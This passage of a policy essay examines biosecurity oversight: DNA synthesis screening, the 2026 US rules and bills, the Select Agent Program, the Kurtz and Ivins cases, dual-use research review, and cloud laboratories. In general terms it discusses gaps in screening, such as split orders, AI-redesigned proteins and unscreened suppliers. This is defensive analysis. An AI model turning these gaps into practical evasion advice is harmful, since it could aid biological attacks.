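The Common Mechanism keeps orders away from third parties without cryptography, so SecureDNA's key servers aren't needed for that purpose. SecureDNA's system has two other benefits. Scientists can add a new threat for every supplier at once without announcing it, and a regulator can check the system's receipts without seeing any sequences. A supplier that runs its own software could leave it out of date for a year, and an inspector would have to go through the supplier's records to find out. The Common Mechanism is probably adequate for large companies that regulators already audit, but receipts are more valuable for the many small suppliers that nobody inspects.

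### Redesigned proteins and divided orders

AI tools that design proteins weakened similarity-based screening, because a redesigned protein may keep its function even though its sequence no longer resembles any on the screening list. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported this problem and a fix in *Science* in October 2025. They tested four screening systems on computer-generated sequences, without making any of the proteins, and worked with the developers on updates. After the updates, the systems flagged an average of about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The team did not publish the most sensitive data but gave them to IBBIS, which vets people who ask for access.

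The repair did not require collecting more information about customers. Split orders are harder to deal with without that information. If someone buys parts of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers, each supplier may see only a harmless-looking part, however good its software is. According to Chaturvedi, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism both assess each order separately. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of SecureDNA's creators, raised the problem of split orders as an objection to the new American policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that shared logs could reveal patterns that no single supplier can see.

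Suppliers have to share some information because no single supplier has all the evidence, but deciding what to share is harder. Matching records by customer would be fairly precise, but an attacker could order under two names. Matching by sequence would catch the second name, but it would also link unrelated laboratories. If 200 laboratories ordered parts of the same influenza gene in one month, there would be 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, almost all of them unrelated laboratories doing ordinary research.

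Under a less intrusive design, suppliers would share only partial matches to the most dangerous pathogens. For each match, they would send a central body disguised versions of the matching piece and the customer's name, address and payment details. The central body would learn who the customers were only if the pieces fitted together and the orders also had one of these details in common. This would miss an attacker who used different details for every order. A complete national register of who orders which genes could catch him, but it would greatly intrude on customers' privacy and be a valuable target for thieves.

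### Whether an order reveals less than a conversation

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy paper from an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA a critical chokepoint because anyone who builds a virus from scratch needs its genome in physical form. On this view, screening orders intrudes less per real threat than reading AI conversations. Ordering DNA is closer to acting than asking a question is, and far fewer people order DNA than talk to AI. Orders also don't contain the confessions, marital problems or half-formed ideas that can appear in AI conversations. Most customers are professionals who expect a supplier to ask what they are doing, as a pharmacist asks for a prescription.

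The numbers support this claim if screening catches even one attacker. In the earlier example of an AI service with ten attackers, a single check flagged about 1,100 innocent users for each attacker it found. If SecureDNA's rate applied to 100,000 DNA customers, it would flag 910 of them. If one of those were an attacker, screening would have flagged 909 innocent customers to find them. The comparison is rough, because a laboratory that orders viral genes every week will trigger flags repeatedly. But a false flag usually means an email and a few days' delay for a DNA customer, which is milder than having a stranger read her private conversations.

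There are good arguments that screening DNA orders is more intrusive than monitoring AI use. AI users can often remain nearly anonymous, while DNA customers have to identify themselves before anyone has a reason to suspect them. A series of orders can reveal a company's unannounced drug, and DNA for a personalized cancer treatment may contain a patient's own mutations. Customers also can't explain their intentions in a sequence, as they could in a conversation with a chatbot.

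Not all attackers need a supplier. According to 王's summary, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Someone who starts with a natural sample may never place a suspicious order.

On balance, the claim is right about the automatic comparison and the questions that follow a match. Those steps reveal little about a person's thoughts, and they happen while refusing an order can still prevent harm. The claim is much less convincing about record-keeping, because suppliers keep their records far longer than AI companies keep most conversations.

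### The rules in December 2026

In May 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carried a notice that a new version was coming. The new version came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The main change, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, is that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

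The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 quotes, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. The larger gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. Baum and colleagues estimate that IGSC members handle 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. Yet *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true because a few companies make most of the DNA, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

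The policy sensibly requires suppliers to report concerns they can't resolve, but verified screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could cause problems. If "flagged" means any match, 100,000 genes would produce about 900 reports at SecureDNA's rate, nearly all about legitimate laboratories, before anyone who knew the customers had reviewed them. The FBI would have the same difficulty as investigators who receive millions of reports from banks. SecureDNA's servers also don't receive the customer's identity, so they could report only which supplier sent the order, unless the developers removed some of the privacy protections they built in. NIST, which will standardize the procedures, should count an order as flagged for direct reporting only if the supplier has reviewed it and still has no good explanation.

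Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on January 29, 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. An American firm that sold only abroad would not be covered.

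Several of the bill's provisions would limit intrusion. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. A supplier with an ambiguous result could ask the government for technical help. To help detect split orders, suppliers would submit information only about potential sequences of concern, in a "privacy-preserving" form. The department or an independent organization would run the system that receives this information. An independent organization would be the better choice because the department, which punishes violations, would not also hold the data.

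Auditors would check that suppliers had screened orders and customers properly, and testers would place deceptive orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem, after which a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Because the penalties are for breaking the screening rules, not for failing to recognize an attacker, a supplier that follows the rules has less reason than a bank to report everyone. But the bill gives a wrongly refused customer no right of appeal. One supplier after another could refuse a start-up with no institutional record, and the start-up should be able to ask an outside expert to review the decision.

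The bill has influential supporters. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) reports that in June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping. The manufacturers' support is more telling because they would pay for the checks, though a universal rule would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about how often attacks would otherwise happen.

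A related House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August 31, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will expire when Congress ends its term in early January 2027 unless they pass first, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is asking the next Congress for a combined version. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar rules within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

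Europe is at a similar stage. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers of sensitive synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, but the European Parliament and member governments must still approve it. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. That would help with large exporters but not with small companies that sell only in their own region.

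Publishing the names of suppliers that don't screen would put pressure on them, but it would also tell attackers which suppliers to use. The funder Sentinel Bio wants at least 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and the rest to be hard to identify (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This is a fair reason to keep individual test results confidential for a while, as NIST does by receiving them without names. It doesn't justify withholding the totals, because regulators can publish how many suppliers failed, how many orders suppliers refused and how many refusals were mistakes without helping attackers choose a supplier.

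### Eight years of customer records

The new American policy requires suppliers to keep records of screening and of their dealings with customers for at least eight years, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That is almost a hundred times as long as the 30 days Anthropic keeps unflagged conversations. The eight-year period dates from 2010 federal guidance, which based it on the statute of limitations for certain terrorism offenses.

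Keeping records for a long time has a clearer purpose for DNA orders than for AI conversations. If an engineered virus appeared, investigators could compare its genome with past orders and perhaps find who had bought part of it. The risk of being traced might also deter an attacker who was confident of passing the first check. But investigators would need to know only who had ordered a matching sequence, and suppliers could preserve that information without keeping a readable copy of every order.

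Baum and colleagues propose that suppliers store orders in disguised form, with several trusted parties holding the keys and releasing them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then disguise the pieces of the outbreak virus in the same way and look for matches. However, exact matching may miss a redesigned sequence that a future program could recognize from the full text. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for eight years if a reviewer found the order troubling, and to replace all other orders with disguised records once the customer had received the DNA and had time to report a defect.

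S. 3741 sets no retention period for customer data. Its one specific protection for customers exempts information they supply for certain purposes, such as detecting divided orders, from public records requests. This would keep a competitor from using a records request to learn what a biotechnology company is making, but it would not stop the Commerce Department from giving the same data to tax or immigration officials, or to an agency interested in a foreign scientist's research. The bill should bar any use of the data other than preventing or investigating biological misuse, and let customers sue if an agency breaks that rule. These changes would not weaken screening, because suppliers do not need to share customer records with immigration officials to decide whether to fill an order.

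## Oversight of laboratories, staff and equipment

Screening DNA orders cannot stop someone who buys a live culture of a dangerous organism or works in a laboratory that keeps one. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. He used a forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). No law barred him from possessing the bacteria. When he grew impatient and phoned to complain about the delivery, his description of his planned experiments alarmed the staff, who alerted the CDC. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

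In 1996, Congress ordered a list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and rules for transferring them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held anthrax bacteria, but CDC's register covered only laboratories that had sent or received the bacteria since 1997. New laws in 2001 and 2002 therefore covered anyone who possessed or used a select agent and restricted who could work with one.

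### What the Select Agent Program checks

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Its list of regulated agents includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and toxins such as ricin, along with diseases of livestock and crops. A laboratory that wants to work with any of them must state which agents it will hold, in which rooms, for what work, and who will have access. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets a certificate, which normally lasts three years, and they can return unannounced. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get permission for each transfer, and immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release.

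Everyone who needs access must pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. The law excludes, among others, anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, employers must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterward.

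The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report lists 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Both numbers have fallen since 2012, when there were more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people by Morse's count. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and the program suspended no registrations.

That year the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about one in 235. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had an adverse ruling about their mental condition. Four appealed, and all lost. The program does not report that any of them wanted a weapon. The check uses legal categories as a crude substitute for judging intent, so an attacker with a clean record would pass it.

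The inventories also produce mostly false alarms. Nine of the 14 matters that the program reported to the FBI in 2024 concerned missing material. One laboratory later found what it had lost, and the program attributed the other eight cases to poor record-keeping. Morse describes a similar pattern from 2004 to 2010, when laboratories reported 88 losses. The program confirmed only one, which involved a fungus, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. These false alarms do little harm because investigators can usually resolve them by checking freezer records, without looking into anyone's private life. But bacteria multiply, so a thief can take a trace from a vial, grow it elsewhere and leave the inventory unchanged. The absence of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything.

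### Dangerous materials or all biological work

The program intrudes deeply on a small group who have chosen to work with unusually dangerous organisms. Extending it to all biology would be much harder to justify. If the FBI checked a million scientists, students and technicians and refused them at the same rate, about 4,300 would lose access to their work, mostly because of immigration status, old convictions or drug use. Nearly all of them would have been working with harmless organisms.

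The case for wider monitoring is that a list of materials leaves gaps. Morse notes that people with some microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature. Laboratories also find dangerous organisms they did not know they had. In 2014, a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH). CDC has proposed a separate form for reporting unexpected finds, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*.

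Private laboratories can go unnoticed. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running into a warehouse that should have been empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. The operators appear to have been selling medical tests, and nobody has shown that they planned an attack. But no federal inspector knew the laboratory existed. A mandatory register of all biological experiments would probably have missed it too, because operators who ignore licensing rules are unlikely to report their experiments.

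Shortening the select agent list can sometimes reduce the burden without losing much protection. In January 2025 the government removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*). In 2024, laboratories had sent CDC's part of the program 1,391 reports of select agents identified in samples, mostly from sick people and animals, and those three species accounted for 240 of the reports. *Trimming tiers* calls for experiments that would show which other agents deserve lighter rules. This is a useful way to apply the necessity condition, because the government would have to keep producing evidence for each restriction.

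### What the rules cost anthrax and Ebola research

Scientists warned that the new laws would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010) by comparing papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the program, as a control. They counted papers and authors, traced which institutions published together, and divided the number of papers by American research funding. The table uses the averages that Morse reports, and its last column is calculated from them.

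| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the cost of regulation. Funding for biodefense rose steeply after the 2001 attacks, and some of the new money may have gone to animal studies or expensive high-containment work, which produce few papers per dollar. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing. His own role is also relevant, because he worked for CDC and co-chaired the committee that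 designed the original rules.

Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions, although authors also left it faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. This decrease is surprising because such research carries less risk, and it suggests that the rules may have discouraged some harmless work.

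Researchers object more to the paperwork than to regulation itself. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 percent had spent research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. This rating is only their opinion, and the survey probably missed people who had failed the check or left the field.

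### Steve Kurtz and the harmless bacteria

On May 11, 2004, Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke to find that his wife had stopped breathing; she had died of heart failure. The emergency workers he called noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria in the house, and the police contacted the FBI. Kurtz belonged to Critical Art Ensemble, a group that made art about biotechnology. The equipment was for testing food for genetic modification, and the bacteria, which were ordinarily harmless, were for a project about the history of germ warfare.

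Agents held the artist for 22 hours and searched his home in protective suits. Within about a week, state health officials found that nothing in the house endangered the public. Prosecutors still took the case to a grand jury and sought evidence under the biological weapons law. A 2001 amendment had made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". An artist working at home has to persuade investigators that his project is real, whereas a university biologist can usually show such a purpose by pointing to a grant.

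The grand jury charged Kurtz only with mail and wire fraud, over $256 worth of bacteria that a geneticist, Robert Ferrell, had bought for him from the American Type Culture Collection. Each man faced up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz.

The first visit was understandable, since the officers had found bacteria beside a woman who had died unexpectedly. The laboratory results were a good independent check and should have ended the matter. Instead, the search for a bioterrorist turned into a four-year prosecution over a purchase form. Harris had also faced a fraud charge over an order from the same supplier, but he had ordered plague and lied about having a laboratory. Investigators responding to a biological alarm should have to close the case once experts clear the material, unless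 they have separate evidence of a serious crime.

### Bruce Ivins and the limits of vetting

Unlike Kurtz, Bruce Ivins had institutional backing as a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He worked on anthrax vaccines there and helped the FBI analyze material from the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI later concluded that he had sent them. It traced the spores genetically to a flask in his care, noted his unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and accused him of submitting a misleading sample. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

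There are serious doubts about the finding. More than 100 people had access to material from the flask. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and GAO criticized the FBI's validation of its genetic tests in 2014. Some colleagues did not believe Ivins could have made so much dried anthrax unnoticed. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement worth about $5.8 million from the government. However, a panel that reviewed Ivins's sealed psychiatric records supported the FBI's conclusion and said his history should have disqualified him from such work.

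If Ivins was guilty, the attacker was someone who would pass nearly every check in the current system. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a 2026 review, calls the letters a suspected insider crime and concludes that background checks are essential, but Ivins presumably passed one, since he kept his access until late 2007, years after FBI checks became compulsory. His records showed no conviction, and an inventory would not have revealed a few drops missing from a flask. If he was innocent, the system failed to detect the actual attacker and helped ruin Ivins.

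Continuous assessment of Tier 1 staff is meant to find what a records check misses, but it also produces false positives. Suppose a psychological screen strict enough to exclude Ivins also flagged 5 percent of other staff. Applied to all 8,902 approved people, it would flag about 445 to find one person like him. Some would lose their careers over an illness that didn't make them dangerous, and others would avoid treatment for fear of losing theirs. A milder response would be to require a second person in the room while a flagged employee works with the agent, and to remove access only if there is evidence of a threat. This takes more staff time, but it would have made secret late-night work much harder.

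### Reviewing research that could be misused

The Select Agent Program controls who can handle an organism, while dual-use review assesses whether an experiment could make an organism more dangerous. Until 2025 the United States conducted this review under policies based on particular pathogens and kinds of experiment, the latest from 2024. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work and requiring officials to replace the 2024 policy.

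The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated July 20, and the White House released it eight days later. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy no longer relies on a limited list of pathogens and instead judges the consequences of each project. The government will not fund research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The Select Agent Program continues under its own rules.

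For the vaccine researcher with the slow-growing virus, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. Before applying for a federal grant, she decides whether her project could produce one of the seven outcomes, and signs a statement of her answer.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five qualified people at her institution helps her weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If the agency wants to fund the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
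4. A single independent federal body reviews these, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
5. If her virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous in a way the policy prohibits, she stops work and notifies the agency within 24 hours.

The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern. At the maximum rate, if a scientist made four false statements, auditors would have a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of examining at least one. Random audits are less intrusive than examining every project in detail, and scientists cannot avoid them by choosing harmless-sounding words. However, auditors must still recognize the danger in the work they examine.

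The definitions are the policy's weakest part. A biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so the policy relies on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" to exclude trivial work. The policy gives no probability for a "substantial risk" or for the "non-trivial likelihood" that triggers a review. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to intimidate everyone who studies infectious disease.

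The suspensions under the 2025 order support the second worry. According to 虎嗅网, they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others involved antibodies. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) cites experts who warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The penalties will also encourage caution, because a scientist who fails to report a problem can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project loses only time. Universities may respond as banks did and report far too much.

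Coverage also depends on federal funding. The policy requires institutions that take federal money for life sciences to look for risky work in their privately funded projects and report it each year, but only encourages other institutions to do so. It exempts purely computational research unless foreign institutions or people of concern take part. The White House will instead convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exemption is sensible on privacy grounds, because review begins when someone proposes to make the organism, not while they are thinking about it.

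As of December 2026, the new system is incomplete. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review process are in place. NIH is also replacing its older biosafety guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend coverage to all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". The wider coverage is easier to defend because most biologists would have to do less.

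### Machines that make DNA and laboratories for hire

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no DNA supplier sees the order. Most of these machines make short pieces that a skilled person has to join together. Under the November 2026 rules, federal grantees must buy the machines from approved suppliers, but a check at the point of sale does not reveal who will be using a machine five years later.

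Contract laboratories run experiments for clients, and automated laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, use robots to carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 protein-making reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. That work was benign, but it would have been impractical for a person to review each reaction. Such laboratories also weaken an old safeguard, because clients no longer need the practical skill to do the experiments themselves.

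| Equipment or service | What it could log | Who would hold the log | A design that records less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchtop synthesizer | Every sequence and user | The owner or manufacturer | Check each sequence in disguised form and report only unresolved refusals |
| Contract laboratory | Clients, samples and protocols | The laboratory | Vet clients and review only work with hazardous organisms |
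| Automated laboratory | Every instruction and measurement | The operator | Check instructions and samples before a run and audit a random selection |

The private comparison that SecureDNA performs for suppliers would work in much the same way on synthesizers. The machine would send disguised pieces of the sequence and print only after receiving approval. The manufacturer would never learn what an ordinary customer was making. Some laboratories keep their equipment off the internet for security, and they would need a local copy of the hazard list, which an owner might extract or disable. Their machines could keep an encrypted log and regularly give an outside body a hash of it. Investigators with a warrant could later read the log and confirm that nobody had altered it.

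Automated laboratories already record nearly everything, because scientists need the details to repeat an experiment. The privacy question is who else can read those records. The operator could use software to screen each set of instructions before the robots start, and call in a biologist only when the software detected hazardous work. The operator could also test incoming samples to confirm that they match the client's description, since disguising a virus is much harder than misdescribing it. The records would stay with the operator, and a regulator would see only totals, unresolved cases and a random selection for audit. A national database of every experiment would add little, and it would hold the unpublished work of thousands of companies.

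Contract laboratories need less new technology because they already know who pays them. American law does not generally require them to vet clients the way approved DNA suppliers must. A rule could require vetting for work with hazardous organisms and exempt routine work. Sharing the names of refused clients would stop an attacker from trying one laboratory after another, but an honest start-up on the list would need a way to get its name removed.

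### Inspectors, hotlines and the FBI's outreach

Community laboratories are shared workshops where amateurs and small companies do biology, usually with harmless organisms. When they began to spread around 2009, many of their members knew what had happened to Kurtz. The FBI approached them openly. Its agents attended student competitions in synthetic biology, agents from local offices introduced themselves to nearby laboratories, and in 2012 the bureau paid for amateur biologists from several countries to attend a meeting in California. The FBI asked the amateurs to call if they noticed something worrying.

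Outreach and inspection detect different problems. An inspector can discover an unlocked freezer or a missing record, but visits too rarely to notice that a member has begun working alone at night or asking how to infect animals. Other members working nearby see this without any new surveillance. They can also recognize harmless work, which the officers in Kurtz's house could not. However, some amateurs suspected that friendly agents were recruiting informants, and an agent who visits often may learn a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. The FBI should keep no files on members who are not the subject of a credible report.

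There are no public figures on how many useful reports the outreach has produced, so its success is unproven. Evidence from ordinary policing is encouraging. Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York in 2009 and found that those who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to alert them to a possible terrorist threat. The study measured only what people said they would do, and people who already liked the police may have given warmer answers to both questions. Still, the finding is plausible, because a person who expects a tip to ruin an innocent friend will hesitate to give one.

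Laboratory staff may be less willing to report a colleague, which can lead to an investigation, than to report a spill, which can lead to medical care. According to the Select Agent Program, its confidential hotlines for safety and security concerns received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. Laboratories reported 273 accidental releases in 2024, and 945 people received medical attention as a result. The comparison is imperfect because reporting accidents is compulsory.

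Trust also depends on whether anyone acts on a report. After Ivins died, a counselor said that Ivins had told her in 2000, a year before the letters, of a plan to poison a young woman. She said she had alerted the police, who told her they could do nothing without the woman's full name or address. In the Harris case, by contrast, a worried supplier reached CDC, which questioned Harris and passed the case on to local officials. Staff and members of community laboratories need a similar contact who understands the biology and can quickly clear a harmless artist before anyone opens a criminal case.
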